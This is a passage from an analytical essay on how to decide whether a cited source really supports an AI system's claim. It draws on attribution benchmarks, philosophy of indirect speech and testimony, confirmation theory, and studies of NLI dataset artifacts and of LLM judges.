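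*CiteEval* proposes replacing the yes-or-no rating with a finer scale. Its ratings also take into account the user's question, the rest of the response and the passages the system retrieved but didn't cite.

Some checkers ask the same question but skip the stage in which the source is hidden. The checker in *SEVA* (2026) receives a claim and a source and must answer "Is this claim attributable to the source?" In one worked example, the claim is about 500 participants from 12 countries and the source describes 500 volunteers from 8 countries, so the right answer is no. In another, the claim is that "the company" was founded in 2004 and has its headquarters in San Francisco. The source describes a technology firm with the same founding year and city, and the label is "Attributable". Under the procedure of Rashkin and colleagues, this claim should fail at the first stage unless earlier text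 identified the company. When the source is visible, it is easy to assume that the two companies are the same.

Rewriting a claim to stand alone can also make it harder to support, because the rewrite adds information that the citation must cover. For example, "It was closed for 11 weeks" needs only a snippet about the closure, but if "it" becomes "the Elm Street bridge", the snippet must also identify the bridge. *LAQuer* (2025) tested methods for finding the source text behind individual facts in an AI system's output. In a small sample rated by hand, the methods struggled with facts rewritten to stand alone. In one case, a method found the text behind several "issues" but not the text that connected them with the Supreme Court.

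When a claim contains a number, the hardest part can be working out what the claim refers to. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) compares the results reported in AI research agents' papers with the agents' own records. The records can contain thousands of entries, many with the same value for different quantities. Finding a matching number is easy, but the checker has to find the entry that the sentence is about.

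### How confident, and which hearer?

AIS resembles the definition from the first RTE challenge, because both rely on an ordinary reader's judgment. Dagan and colleagues set a vague threshold for RTE, "most likely true", but Rashkin and colleagues let whoever uses AIS choose the threshold. One developer could require 60% confidence and another 99%, and both would be applying AIS correctly.

The definition also doesn't specify what the hearer knows. Rashkin and colleagues call the generic hearer an idealisation and acknowledge that real raters differ in background knowledge and strictness. One of their examples, about the total length of a film trilogy, works only for a hearer who knows which films belong to it. They also loosened their description of the aim. In the preprint, they described AIS as assessing whether statements are "derivable" from a source, and in the journal version they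 changed this to "corroborated", although the test stayed the same.

This matters in practice when a sentence in the source gives only a surname. One response credited the musician John Mayer with creating a charity fund. The document's sentence about creating the fund has only "mayer", though the full name appears later in a mention of merchandise. The annotators accepted the response, but the experts didn't. Another response named Ann Veneman, a former US agriculture secretary, but its document used only "she" and "Veneman". Three of the five annotators rejected that response. The researchers eventually had to explain in their instructions when a surname is enough.

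However, the phrase "according to" directs attention to what the source puts forward rather than what is probably true. Most people would guess that lorries took another route while the Elm Street bridge was closed, but few would accept "According to the passage, lorries were sent another way". That claim probably meets Dagan and colleagues' definition, but it should fail AIS at almost any level of confidence. "According to the passage, four piers had no cracks" is harder to judge, and the result could depend on the choice of hearer and threshold.

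### When the wording misleads

The instructions for raters are stricter than the definition about misleading sentences. An explicature has to preserve only the circumstances in which a sentence is true, but sentences often mislead through implicature, which the definition doesn't mention. For example, the Elm Street passage strictly entails "Inspectors found cracks in one pier", so a literal-minded hearer could affirm that misleading sentence after "According to the passage".

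Raters had to fail such a sentence, because their instructions were to reject text that was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed even slight details. The instructions also borrowed a question from the ethics handbook of NPR, the US public broadcaster, about whether a source would agree with a journalist's interpretation. Whoever wrote the Elm Street passage would surely object to "one pier".

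This question in the instructions requires the hearer to imagine how the source's author would react, whereas the definition relies on the hearer's own judgment. A developer who copies only the definition into a prompt loses the protection of considering the author's reaction.

### Accurate reports that change the words

"According to *P*, *s*" is closely related to what philosophers call an indirect speech report, such as "Galileo said that the earth moves". If philosophers had a firm rule for when these reports are accurate, AIS could borrow it.

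Davidson (1968), in *On Saying That*, treats "Galileo said that the earth moves" as two utterances. The first is "Galileo said that", and the word "that" points to the second, "The earth moves". The report is true if something Galileo said has the same import as the reporter's second utterance, which makes Galileo and the reporter "samesayers". Galileo didn't have to use English, and an AI-written claim likewise doesn't have to share any words with its source.

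But Davidson leaves samesaying undefined and doubts that it has sharp boundaries. Suppose someone tells us there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, then adds that it is roundish and wrinkled, that it costs a dime, and that they squeeze two or three for breakfast. At some point it becomes wrong to report them as having said that there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, because they evidently mean an orange. Davidson argues that there is no fact about exactly where that point lies, since we can't fully separate what people mean by their words from what they believe. So even a word-for-word copy of a sentence can misreport its source, and a checker may need the surrounding text to tell whether it does.

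Cappelen and Lepore (1997), in *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and Theory of Meaning*, go further. They argue that an accurate report needn't have the same content as the words it reports, and they give a range of examples:

- Someone says that they bought a pair of shoes and then ate lunch. We can report that they said they bought a pair of shoes.
- Bill Clinton describes an economic programme at length, and a journalist reports, "Clinton says he'll cut taxes". This can be accurate even if Clinton never used those words or anything that translates into them.
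- A professor, asked whether Alice passed an exam, replies, "I didn't fail any students." We can report that the professor said Alice passed.
- After a terrible talk, someone remarks sarcastically that it was really good. Reporting that they said the talk was really good is wrong, although it repeats their words.

These examples partly support AIS, because they show that ordinary speakers accept summaries and paraphrases without demanding identical meaning. But Cappelen and Lepore conclude that a report's accuracy depends partly on its audience and purpose, so a report can be right in one conversation and wrong in another. This is a difficulty for AIS because Rashkin and colleagues assume two generic speakers who communicate by text and know nothing about each other. That assumption removes much of the information that Cappelen and Lepore think determines whether a report is accurate.

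One possible fix is a stricter phrase, such as "literally, according to the paragraph". *Semantic theory and indirect speech* (1998) defends a link between what a sentence means and what a speaker *literally* says with it. *What is meant by 'what is said'?*, another reply from that year, defends a similar link by using "saying" in a narrower sense, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's work. But Cappelen and Lepore had already objected that in everyday use, people who ask "Is that literally what they said?" usually want the exact words. If raters understood the stricter phrase that way, they would reject Harrison's age, which the paragraph never gives.

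Davies, in *A (contingent) content-parthood analysis of indirect speech reports*, suggests that a report has to give part of the content of the original. This notion of parthood explains why "I bought a pair of shoes and then I ate lunch and I bought a pair of shoes" sounds wrong if there was only one purchase, since the last clause repeats part of what came before. Parthood is more selective than entailment. "Heidi died" entails "Heidi died or the moon is made of cheese", but the second sentence isn't part of the content of the first.

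On this account, however, some parts of what a speaker said depend on facts outside the original utterance. "Alice passed" is part of what the professor said only if Alice was in the class and everyone who didn't fail passed. Someone checking a citation may not know either fact, even if the people in the conversation did.

*What Is Said and Indirect Speech Reports* (Odrowąż-Sypniewska, 2012) draws distinctions that are more useful for writing instructions. A reporter may try to stay as close as possible to what the speaker literally said, or may report what they think the speaker meant. They may also adapt either kind of report to help a particular audience understand it. In every case except a literal report that hasn't been adapted, the reporter adds something and may be responsible for it, and the original speaker can object even if the audience finds the report accurate.

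An example she takes from the philosopher Steven Gross shows why that objection matters. A speaker who knows nothing about Julia's family says that Julia went to the Whole Foods. Someone else reports that the speaker said Ann's younger daughter went to the supermarket. If Ann had kept this daughter secret, Ann might accuse the speaker of revealing the secret, although the reporter added the family connection.

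An AI system can likewise add a fact from elsewhere and cite the source for it. The literature on speech reports therefore weakens the case for AIS as a definition, because people use "said that" for reports that a citation checker should reject. The test is more reliable when the instructions require claims to report the source closely and let raters fail additions that the source's author could disown.

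## What if the source is only repeating someone else?

The Elm Street passage ends with "A council spokesman claimed that the last repairs would be finished by June", and the AI system wrote *The last repairs will be finished by June*. If the work overran until August, the passage would still be accurate, because the spokesman did make that claim, but the AI system's sentence would be false. The passage therefore doesn't entail that sentence.

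The writer of the passage didn't vouch for what the spokesman said. Some readers will still feel that the passage gives them a reason to expect the repairs by June, since a council ought to know about its own bridge, but that reason depends on the spokesman.

### What the writer vouches for

Zaenen and colleagues illustrate author commitment with two sentences about a spy. Someone who writes "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" is committed to Ames having been one. If the sentence begins "According to the press" instead, the writer isn't committed and could go on to argue that the press was wrong. Both sentences attribute the same statement to the press, so a program that looks only for who said what can't distinguish them.

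The choice of verb can make the same difference. "Realize", as in the sentences about Kerry and Bush, and "acknowledge" are both factive verbs. "Bill acknowledges that the earth is round" commits both Bill and the writer to the claim that the earth is round. If the passage had read "A council spokesman acknowledged that the repairs were behind schedule", a checker could accept "The repairs were behind schedule". "Claimed" does not commit the writer in this way, and it can signal that the writer has doubts.

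A writer can also assert something of their own while reporting someone else's statement. In the full version of the sentence about Hanssen, the clause "who sold FBI secrets to the Russians" comes after "The New York Times reported that", but Zaenen and colleagues still attribute it to the writer of the sentence. A checker therefore can't assume that everything after a reporting verb is only someone else's claim. If a source reads "A spokesman claimed that the bridge, which was closed for 11 weeks, would be fully repaired by June", the checker should normally accept that the bridge was closed for 11 weeks, but not that it would be fully repaired by June.

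One item in the first RTE challenge treated a reported statement as fact. In the text, a statement "said to be from al Qaida" claimed that the group had killed one American and kidnapped another in Riyadh. The claim to be checked was that a US citizen working in Riyadh "has been kidnapped", and the official label was "true". Zaenen and colleagues object that readers may assume that the writer is trustworthy, but not that the writer's sources are. This writer hedged twice, by attributing the kidnapping to a statement and by saying only that the statement was "said to be from" al Qaida.

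The label makes more sense under the organisers' own "most likely true" definition, since an annotator who thought that al Qaida seldom invented kidnappings could reasonably have said yes. But nothing in the text supports that opinion of al Qaida.

In another item, the claim avoids this problem. The text described female employees suing Wal-Mart, who "claim" that it kept them out of management because they were women. The claim was that Wal-Mart "is sued for sexual discrimination". Zaenen and colleagues dislike this item too, because classifying the complaint takes legal knowledge. But the claim can be true even if Wal-Mart didn't discriminate, since people can sue a company for something it didn't do.

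### When verbs and negation combine

A sentence can stack several verbs, with a "not" somewhere among them, and the writer's commitment then depends on the whole stack. Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen, in *Computing relative polarity for textual inference*, describe a program that calculates it. The program relies on a table of what each verb implies in an affirmative and in a negated sentence. These are some of the entries, reworded:

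| Verb | Affirmative sentence | Negated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| manage to | it happened | it didn't happen |
| forget to | it didn't happen | it happened |
| force to | it happened | no commitment |
| refuse to | it didn't happen | no commitment |
| attempt to | no commitment | it didn't happen |
| hesitate to | no commitment | it happened |
| forget that | it is true | it is true |
| pretend that | it is false | it is false |
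| want to | no commitment | no commitment |

In "Ed did not forget to force Dave to leave", the program starts at the outside, where "not" puts "forget to" in a negative setting. According to the table, someone who did not forget to do something did it, so Ed forced Dave. This puts "force to" in a positive setting, which commits the writer to Dave having left. Without "not", Ed would have forgotten to force Dave, and Dave might or might not have left. Adding a verb can also create a commitment. "Ed attempted to leave" allows for Ed leaving or staying, but "Ed refused to attempt to leave" commits the writer to Ed not having left.

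The program makes this calculation at every level of the sentence, not just the outermost one. "John believes that Ed managed to leave" doesn't commit the writer to a view on whether Ed left. But "managed to leave" still implies "left" within John's beliefs, so Nairn and colleagues want the program to infer that John believes that Ed left. The same goes for reported speech. "The spokesman claimed that workers had managed to seal the cracks" supports "The spokesman claimed that workers had sealed the cracks", but it doesn't support "Workers sealed the cracks". An AI system can therefore paraphrase what a speaker said, as long as it still attributes the claim to the speaker.

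Reporting verbs are harder to put in a table. Nairn and colleagues looked at examples on the web and found that writers who used "did not mention that" nearly always believed the claim that followed, while "did not report that" sometimes suggested that the claim was false. "Did not deny that" suggests that the claim is true, whereas "denied that" leaves the writer uncommitted. If the Elm Street passage had included "The spokesman did not deny that the bridge had been close to collapse", many readers would have concluded that it had been, even though the writer had only suggested this and could still withdraw the suggestion.

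### Does a reader need a reason to believe the spokesman?

Philosophers of testimony study the step from "the spokesman said so" to "it is so." In *Of Miracles*, Hume argues that we trust witnesses only because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. He adds that we have reason for suspicion when witnesses contradict one another, are few, have a doubtful character, hesitate, insist too violently, or have an interest in what they affirm. A spokesman for the council repairing the bridge has an obvious interest in the work seeming to be on schedule.

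The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this position reductionism. In the version Elizabeth Fricker defends, a hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. The main motive is to avoid gullibility. Without this requirement, a reader could be justified in believing a random blogger just because nothing had raised doubts. Google's overview repeated Thomas Germain's made-up hot-dog victory from such a blog.

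Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought that trust comes first. *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* quotes a 1764 passage in which he holds that God gave people "a propensity to speak truth" and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them. C.A.J. Coady later objected to Hume's side that nobody has the time to check enough testimony to establish that it is generally reliable, and that anyone who tried would have to rely on other people's word.

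Tyler Burge gave Reid's view its best-known modern form, the Acceptance Principle. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) describes it as the principle that people are entitled to accept what someone presents as true, provided that they understand it and have no stronger reasons not to. The writer of the passage presents as true only that the spokesman made a claim. To accept the AI system's sentence about June, a reader has to apply the principle again, this time to the spokesman, and the word "claimed" may itself be a reason not to accept what he said. Fricker's reader also has to decide whether to believe the spokesman, and needs to know something about his record to do so. On both theories, citing the passage is not enough to support the sentence about June.

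Burge's principle is harder to apply to machine-written text. According to Graham, Burge's argument begins from the idea that an intelligible assertion, on the face of it, indicates a rational source. Burge also takes trust to be reliable in "normal conditions", which Graham understands as the conditions in which people's command of language evolved and developed. Those conditions did not include language models. The entitlement can still hold outside them, but only while the hearer has no reason to think that conditions have changed, and the label "AI Overview" is arguably such a reason.

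Hume's approach is easier to apply to AI systems, because a measured rate of supported statements is a track record. But Fricker's objection to judging testimony as a whole also applies. People are more reliable on some subjects than others, and the same may be true of AI systems, so a rate measured on health questions is weak evidence about an answer on bridge repairs.

### The teacher who doesn't believe the lesson

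Documents often repeat other people's claims without attribution. A reporter may have copied "closed for 11 weeks" from a press release without checking it. The passage supports the claim because it states the figure outright, but it is less obvious that readers can learn the figure from a reporter who doesn't know whether it is correct. Many philosophers have argued that they can't, because testimony can only pass on knowledge that the speaker already has.

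Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* quotes a well-known counterexample by Jennifer Lackey. Stella, a schoolteacher, believes in creationism on faith but accepts that the scientific evidence is against it and thinks she ought to teach what the evidence supports. After consulting reliable books, she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils apparently come to know this, although Stella doesn't believe it. Lackey concludes that what matters is whether a speaker's statements are reliable, whatever the speaker's state of mind.

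One reply is that someone further back did know, such as whoever wrote the books. Carter and Nickel therefore describe a chain in which nobody knows. A religious physicist observes a particle whose existence would disprove one of the physicist's beliefs. Two referees of the same faith repeat the experiment and approve the paper, and Stella teaches the result. None of them believes it, but her pupils still seem to learn it. Burge answers cases like this by saying that the chain as a whole has the knowledge. Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic. They point out that people can learn from a scientific instrument that displays its readings in words, without anyone having to insist that the instrument knows anything.

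On Lackey's account, then, people can learn from an AI system that has no beliefs, as long as its statements are reliable. A groundedness checker tests one part of that reliability, whether the answer matches the source. The source also has to be reliable, and the system has to be selective about which sources it repeats. In another of Lackey's cases, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. Kevin tells Quinn that he is moving to Brooklyn, which is true, and Kevin certainly knows it. Lackey denies that Quinn comes to know it from being told, because Quinn would have believed Kevin even with massive evidence that Kevin was lying. A system that restates whatever it retrieves has the same fault, even when it retrieves good pages.

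The citation doesn't make the sentence about June accurate, even if readers take the link to mean that the system is only reporting what the passage says. "According to the passage, the last repairs will be finished by June" is still a misreport, because the passage only attributes that claim to the spokesman. Readers also probably don't take the link that way. Sebastian Kletzl argues that when a lecturer on Plato's *Parmenides* switches between reporting a statement as Plato's and simply making it, the audience understands both as reports. But Carter and Nickel reply that pupils in a science class take a flat statement as a fact, and that a teacher who knows this and adds no qualification can't claim to have been reporting. Most readers of a search summary are probably more like the pupils than the lecture audience.

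### Speculation and insinuation

A source can also make a statement in its own voice without fully vouching for it. Goldberg (2010), in *Assertion, Testimony and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, compares asserting with speculating. Someone who speculates that the repairs will end in June puts forward the same proposition as someone who asserts it. Both are wrong if the repairs end in August, but only the person who asserts it claims to have good grounds.

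Goldberg imagines a speaker with such high standards that her speculations are more reliable than most people's assertions. A hearer can learn from her speculations, but only by knowing how reliable they have been. Goldberg argues that, in general, the further a statement falls short of assertion, the more work a hearer has to do before relying on it. An AI system that restates a guess as a fact hides from readers that they need to do this work. A checker that compares only propositions won't detect the change, because the proposition is still the same.

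Gossip raises the same problem. Kauffeld and Fields, in *The Presumption of Veracity in Testimony and Gossip*, describe it as a form of assertion in which the speaker withholds or heavily qualifies any commitment to its truth. An AI system that repeats gossip as plain fact adds a commitment the speaker didn't make.

When a speaker insinuates something, the hearer has to work out the message. Fricker (2012), in *Stating and Insinuating*, argues that a speaker takes full responsibility for the truth of a message only by stating it explicitly. Hall and Mazzarella (2023) report wide agreement that speakers bear more responsibility for what they say than for what they implicate. One explanation is that hearers infer an implicature themselves and so share responsibility for it. Zaenen and colleagues hold writers responsible for common implicatures too. The two positions are compatible if responsibility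 comes in degrees.

A speaker's responsibility for a claim can't depend on explicit wording alone. At a US Senate hearing in 2017, James Comey, the former FBI director, testified that President Trump had expressed the "hope" that Comey would let an investigation of Michael Flynn go. Camp's *The hot potato of interpretive responsibility* describes how Senator Risch seized on that word, suggesting that the law can hold people to explicit threats and claims but not to hopes. The Blog of the APA's *Philosophy in the Contemporary World* (2017) points out that if even the remotest alternative reading cleared a speaker, anyone could escape responsibility by insinuating.

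In the Elm Street passage, only the word "claimed" hints at doubt about the June date. If the AI system had written "The June date is doubtful", it would have stated what the writer at most suggested, and the writer could fairly object. Writing "The spokesman said" omits the hint, but this is a much smaller change than omitting the spokesman.

### Who answers for a claim that someone passes on?

Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) argues that telling people something is different from giving them evidence. The speaker openly takes responsibility for the truth of the statement, which makes it a reason to believe. Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) similarly describes the speaker as taking on part of the hearer's responsibility. On this view, the spokesman took responsibility for the June date, and the reporter only for reporting the spokesman correctly.

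A hearer who passes the claim on can then refer any challenge back to the speaker. Baker and Clark credit Goldberg with this idea, which they call epistemic buck-passing. It works only if the attribution is kept. Readers who see "A council spokesman claimed" know whom to ask if the scaffolding is still up after June, but if the AI system omits those words, they will follow the citation to a reporter who never made the promise.

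The usual objection to Moran and Hinchman concerns eavesdroppers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Evelyn, who overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. Your friend gave the assurance only to you, but Evelyn seems to have just as good a reason to believe it. People who read a web page through an AI system are in much the same position, because the page's author was addressing other readers. If the objection is right, they have as much evidence as those readers, although they may have less right to complain.

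Philosophers disagree about whether the AI system can take responsibility itself. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that it can't. They adopt Robert Brandom's view that asserting is an action that requires moral agency, and conclude that if nobody can hold machines responsible, machines can't testify. *AI assertion* requires that the system's outputs have the function of describing things and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. Models without fine-tuning fail the first requirement. Training a model for groundedness might help it meet that requirement, but would not by itself expose it to sanctions.

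*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* rejects the idea that a chatbot could instead speak as someone else's proxy, and finds that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. Either chatbots don't really speak, or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* takes the first option, arguing that people who assert something publicly should stake some reputation on it. By contrast, Löschke, in *Credible LLMs*, accepts that language models already take part in testimonial exchanges and proposes judging them by their credibility rather than their trustworthiness.

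This dispute matters less when an answer cites its sources, because the reader can rely on the people who wrote them. The system only has to preserve what they said. In *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, Malmgren quotes Burge's description of a "purely preservative" process, which "adds no force to a justification or entitlement" and keeps a content available "with its judgmental force". A machine that can't assert anything could still preserve statements in this sense. The sentence about June keeps the content but not the force, because it presents one spokesman's claim as fact.

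### A chain of three links

AI-written text also ends up on web pages, where other AI systems find and cite it. Suppose the June date is repeated this way three times, with each text citing the one before.

| Text | Wording | Who answers for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Elm Street passage | A council spokesman claimed that the last repairs would be finished by June. | The spokesman |
| First AI answer | The council says that the last repairs will be finished by June. | The council |
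| Travel website | The last repairs are due to be finished by June. | Nobody named |
| Second AI answer | The last repairs will be finished by June. | Only the AI system |

Comparing the last sentence with the passage shows that it leaves out the spokesman and any sign of doubt. A lenient checker could still accept each link on its own, because spokesmen speak for councils, a council's statement about its own work is close to a schedule, and work due by June is usually finished by June. The second AI answer also appears to have a source of its own, the travel website.

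This can happen because none of the three links is a strict entailment. The spokesman may have spoken without authority, for example, and work due by June can run late. If every link were a strict entailment, the first text in the chain would entail the last, because when one text entails a second and the second entails a third, the first also entails the third.

A chain of texts doesn't preserve "most likely true" in the same way. Suppose a chain has three steps, each text makes the next one 90% likely, and a checker accepts anything at 90% or above. The chance that all three steps hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the final claim can fall well below the checker's threshold even though every step met it. Hume opens *Of Miracles* with a related argument from the churchman John Tillotson, that the evidence of the Apostles must have grown weaker as it passed to their disciples.

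Even the 73% figure is right only if nothing in the earlier texts counts against the later steps. If the Elm Street passage had also mentioned that the council had already missed two deadlines, the first AI answer could have left this out and still reported the council's position correctly. Someone who read only that answer would have good reason to expect the repairs by June, but someone who read the passage would not.

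Passing the "according to" test at each link in a chain doesn't guarantee passing it across the whole chain either. According to the passage, the spokesman gave a June date, and according to the spokesman, the repairs will be finished by then. It doesn't follow that, according to the passage, they will be finished by then. A checker that compares the second AI answer only with the travel website can't detect the missing attribution, because the spokesman was dropped two links earlier. It would have to follow the citations back to the passage.

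## Is a plausible claim a supported claim?

A lenient checker could accept each step in the chain about the June date because each text made the next one likely. But a claim can also be likely for reasons unrelated to its source. *Cars use the bridge* was likely before anyone read the Elm Street passage, because cars use most street bridges. *Lorries were sent another way during the closure* becomes likely once a reader knows the bridge was closed for 11 weeks. *The bridge was closed for 11 weeks* is stated in the passage itself. A hurried reader might accept all three claims, but a reader who checked the citation would find only the closure there.

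### Probable, or more probable than before

Confirmation theory is the philosophical study of how evidence bears on a claim that it doesn't entail. Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, describe its subject as inductive "support". Rudolf Carnap, one of the field's pioneers, distinguished two senses of "confirmation". "Firmness" is how probable a claim *h* is given the evidence *e*, written P(h|e). "Increase in firmness" is how much the evidence has raised the claim's probability, which we can measure as P(h|e) − P(h), where P(h) is the probability of the claim before we consider the evidence.

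Whether a claim is plausible and whether a source supports it are different questions, and they can have opposite answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) gives the example of a positive test for a very rare disease. The patient is probably still healthy, so the disease is not firmly confirmed, but the test has made it more probable. The statistician I. J. Good thought only an increase in probability should count as confirmation. He argued that we shouldn't say evidence confirmed a claim if it left the claim almost certain but less certain than before.

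Here are some invented probabilities for three of the claims about the bridge.

| Claim | Before reading | After reading | Increase | Share of doubt removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars use the bridge. | .97 | .98 | .01 | .33 |
| The bridge was close to collapse when it was shut. | .01 | .30 | .29 | .29 |
| Lorries were sent another way during the closure. | .02 | .95 | .93 | .95 |

The claim about cars is probable, but the passage barely raises its probability. The passage makes a near-collapse 30 times as probable as before, but still unlikely. The claim about lorries is probable, and the passage makes it much more probable than before.

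The last column divides the increase by the doubt before reading, 1 − P(h). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this measure as a way of extending entailment to uncertain cases, because it reaches 1 when the evidence entails the claim. It also reverses the order of the first two rows. The passage adds only .01 to the probability of the claim about cars, but that is a third of the .03 of doubt. Philosophers disagree about which of several proposed measures of increase is best, so a developer scoring support this way would have to choose one, and the choice could decide which claims pass.

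### Why neither sense is what a checker needs

A checker that accepted every claim whose probability was at least .95 would accept *Cars use the bridge*. It would also accept "Paris is the capital of France" with the Elm Street passage as its citation, because a test of firmness alone lets any page support any well-known fact.

Requiring an increase in probability solves that problem but accepts the near-collapse, which a sensible reader of the passage would still think false. It also accepts details that have nothing to do with the source. Take the sentence *The bridge, which carries 20,000 vehicles a day, was closed for 11 weeks*. Suppose that before reading, the closure had a probability of .01 and the traffic figure .10, and that the two are independent. The whole sentence then starts at .001. If the passage raises the closure to .98, the sentence rises to .098, which is 98 times its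 earlier value, even though the passage contains no traffic figure. This increase is smaller than the increase for the closure alone, but it still meets the requirement. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction.

A checker could require both a high probability and a large increase. The claim about lorries would pass even though the passage doesn't mention lorries.

Some claims that a source states would fail this test because reading the source wouldn't raise the reader's probability for them. Thomas Germain's blog post supports the claim about the hot-dog win, but anyone who knows that the championship never took place will give the win a probability of about zero both before and after reading the post. A reader who is already certain that the bridge was closed for 11 weeks gives that claim a probability of 1, which no source can raise.

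A developer could instead ask how probable the claim would be if everything in the source were true. The hot-dog win and the 11 weeks would both have a probability of 1. The lorries would stay at about .95, so whether that claim counted as supported would depend on the cut-off. A cut-off of 1 amounts to strict entailment, and any lower cut-off would count some good guesses as supported.

Probabilities also depend on who assigns them. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the permissive view, people may start from different probabilities as long as each person's probabilities follow the mathematical rules. A local driver and a visitor could therefore reach different results for the same claim and passage without either misreading the passage.

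### The case for counting evidence as support

Glickman and Dagan (2005), who helped organise the first RTE challenge that year, defended an evidential reading in *A Probabilistic Setting and Lexical Cooccurrence Model for Textual Entailment*. They proposed that a text "probabilistically entails" a claim if it raises the claim's probability, and added that most applications would also need the resulting probability to be high. In their example, a program has to answer "Does John speak French?" and finds a text stating that John was born in France. The text doesn't settle the question, but ignoring it would leave someone who wants an answer worse off.

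Their definition depends on the probability of the claim given that somebody wrote the text, which can differ from its probability given that the text is true. Most people whose fathers were born in Italy were born there too. But when a writer mentions that someone's father was born in Italy, the person was usually born elsewhere. Glickman and Dagan therefore expect that "His father was born in Italy" does not probabilistically entail "He was born in Italy". The same reasoning explains why *Four piers had no cracks* seems acceptable, since the reporter mentioned only two damaged piers.

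A source can support a claim that it neither states nor entails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, telescopic sightings were crucial evidence for Newton's law of gravitation, even though astronomers' reports of spots on a telescopic image share no vocabulary with the law and don't entail it. A research agent that could write only what its sources state could not draw such a conclusion. Evidence can also support several rival claims at once. If antibiotics fail to cure an infection of unknown origin, the failure gives some support to each of several viral diagnoses, though at most one may be right.

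These are good reasons for AI systems to draw conclusions from evidence, but they can do so without citing a source as if it stated the conclusion. An AI system can write "The bridge was closed for 11 weeks, so lorries probably took another route", and cite the passage for the closure. Readers can then check the closure against the passage and judge the inference. If the system writes only "Lorries were sent another way", with the same citation, readers can't tell that it made an inference.

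A program may also estimate what usually goes together instead of weighing the evidence. To test their idea, Glickman and Dagan built a program that took each word in a claim and found the word in the text that best predicted it. It measured this by the share of documents containing the text's word that also contained the claim's word, then multiplied the shares for all the claim's words to get a score. If many articles about closed bridges mention lorries, a claim about lorries gets a good score even if the article being checked doesn't mention them. The program was right on 59% of the RTE items, which put it among the best systems in the competition.

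### Finding the label without the source

Checkers such as TRUE were trained on NLI datasets. If a program can score well on those datasets without reading the source, a high score is weak evidence that it can check a citation.

Two teams tested this in 2018 by hiding the source. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the claims alone. It scored 67% on SNLI and between 52% and 54% on MultiNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 34% and 35%, respectively.

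Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. On six of them, their program did better than always guessing the most common label. It scored 69% on SNLI. On a dataset that researchers had converted from older linguistic annotations, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system with access to the source had scored 80.6%.

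Much of the SNLI result came from how workers wrote claims to fit an assigned label. To write a caption that was definitely true, they often made the original vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "field" with "outdoors". To write one that might be true, they added an adjective or a purpose. To write a false one, they used words such as "nobody" and "sleeping", or mentioned a cat. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example began with two dogs running through a field and its sample answers included "There are animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

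Only some of these clues have to do with plausibility. An educated reader would accept "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", a claim from one of the ten datasets, without a source. But the word "nobody" is a clue only because of how the workers wrote. Poliak and colleagues draw a similar distinction and are more tolerant of programs that use knowledge of the world than of programs that exploit quirks in the data. Both are faults in a program that checks citations, because its answer would be the same whichever page the citation led to.

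The systems of the time did use the source to some extent. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test items by whether their classifier had labelled them correctly. The best of three full NLI systems scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the items the classifier had got right and 72.7% on those it had got wrong.

Removing the easy items doesn't fix a dataset. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will then mostly appear in the other two groups and become a clue to those. Also, some easy items test real inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal". Later researchers tried several other remedies:

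- *HypoNLI* (2020) lists more varied wording, automatic filtering, and several rounds of annotation.
- *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) changes the training instead. A second classifier tries to guess the label from the model's internal representation of the claim, and training adjusts the representation to make that harder.
- *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to examples that have strong clues in the claim.

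Dataset builders can also run the test before releasing their data. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, two models scored 21% to 29% without the source, below the 33% expected from guessing, and 76% to 88% with it.

The problem remains when AI systems write the claims. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), three language models recreated part of SNLI, and classifiers that saw only the new claims were right 86% to 96% of the time. But the paper also cites evidence that NLI models still use the source even when they could do well without it. A high score from the claims alone therefore shows a fault in the test, and it takes a different experiment to find out whether a particular checker judges from the claim alone.

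### Judges that already know the answer

A language model can also label a claim as supported without relying on the source, because it already classifies the claim as true. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by changing the source and keeping the claim. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't. The study also checked whether each model labeled the claim true when given no source. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were about twice as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" for claims they had labeled true as for other claims.

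Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have made similar mistakes. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, January 2026) tested 13 judges. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, for example by changing the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. The judge should then accept a candidate that gave 126 and reject one that gave 10.

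These results are for SciQ, a set of school science questions, with the reference replaced by a random answer of the same type. All figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

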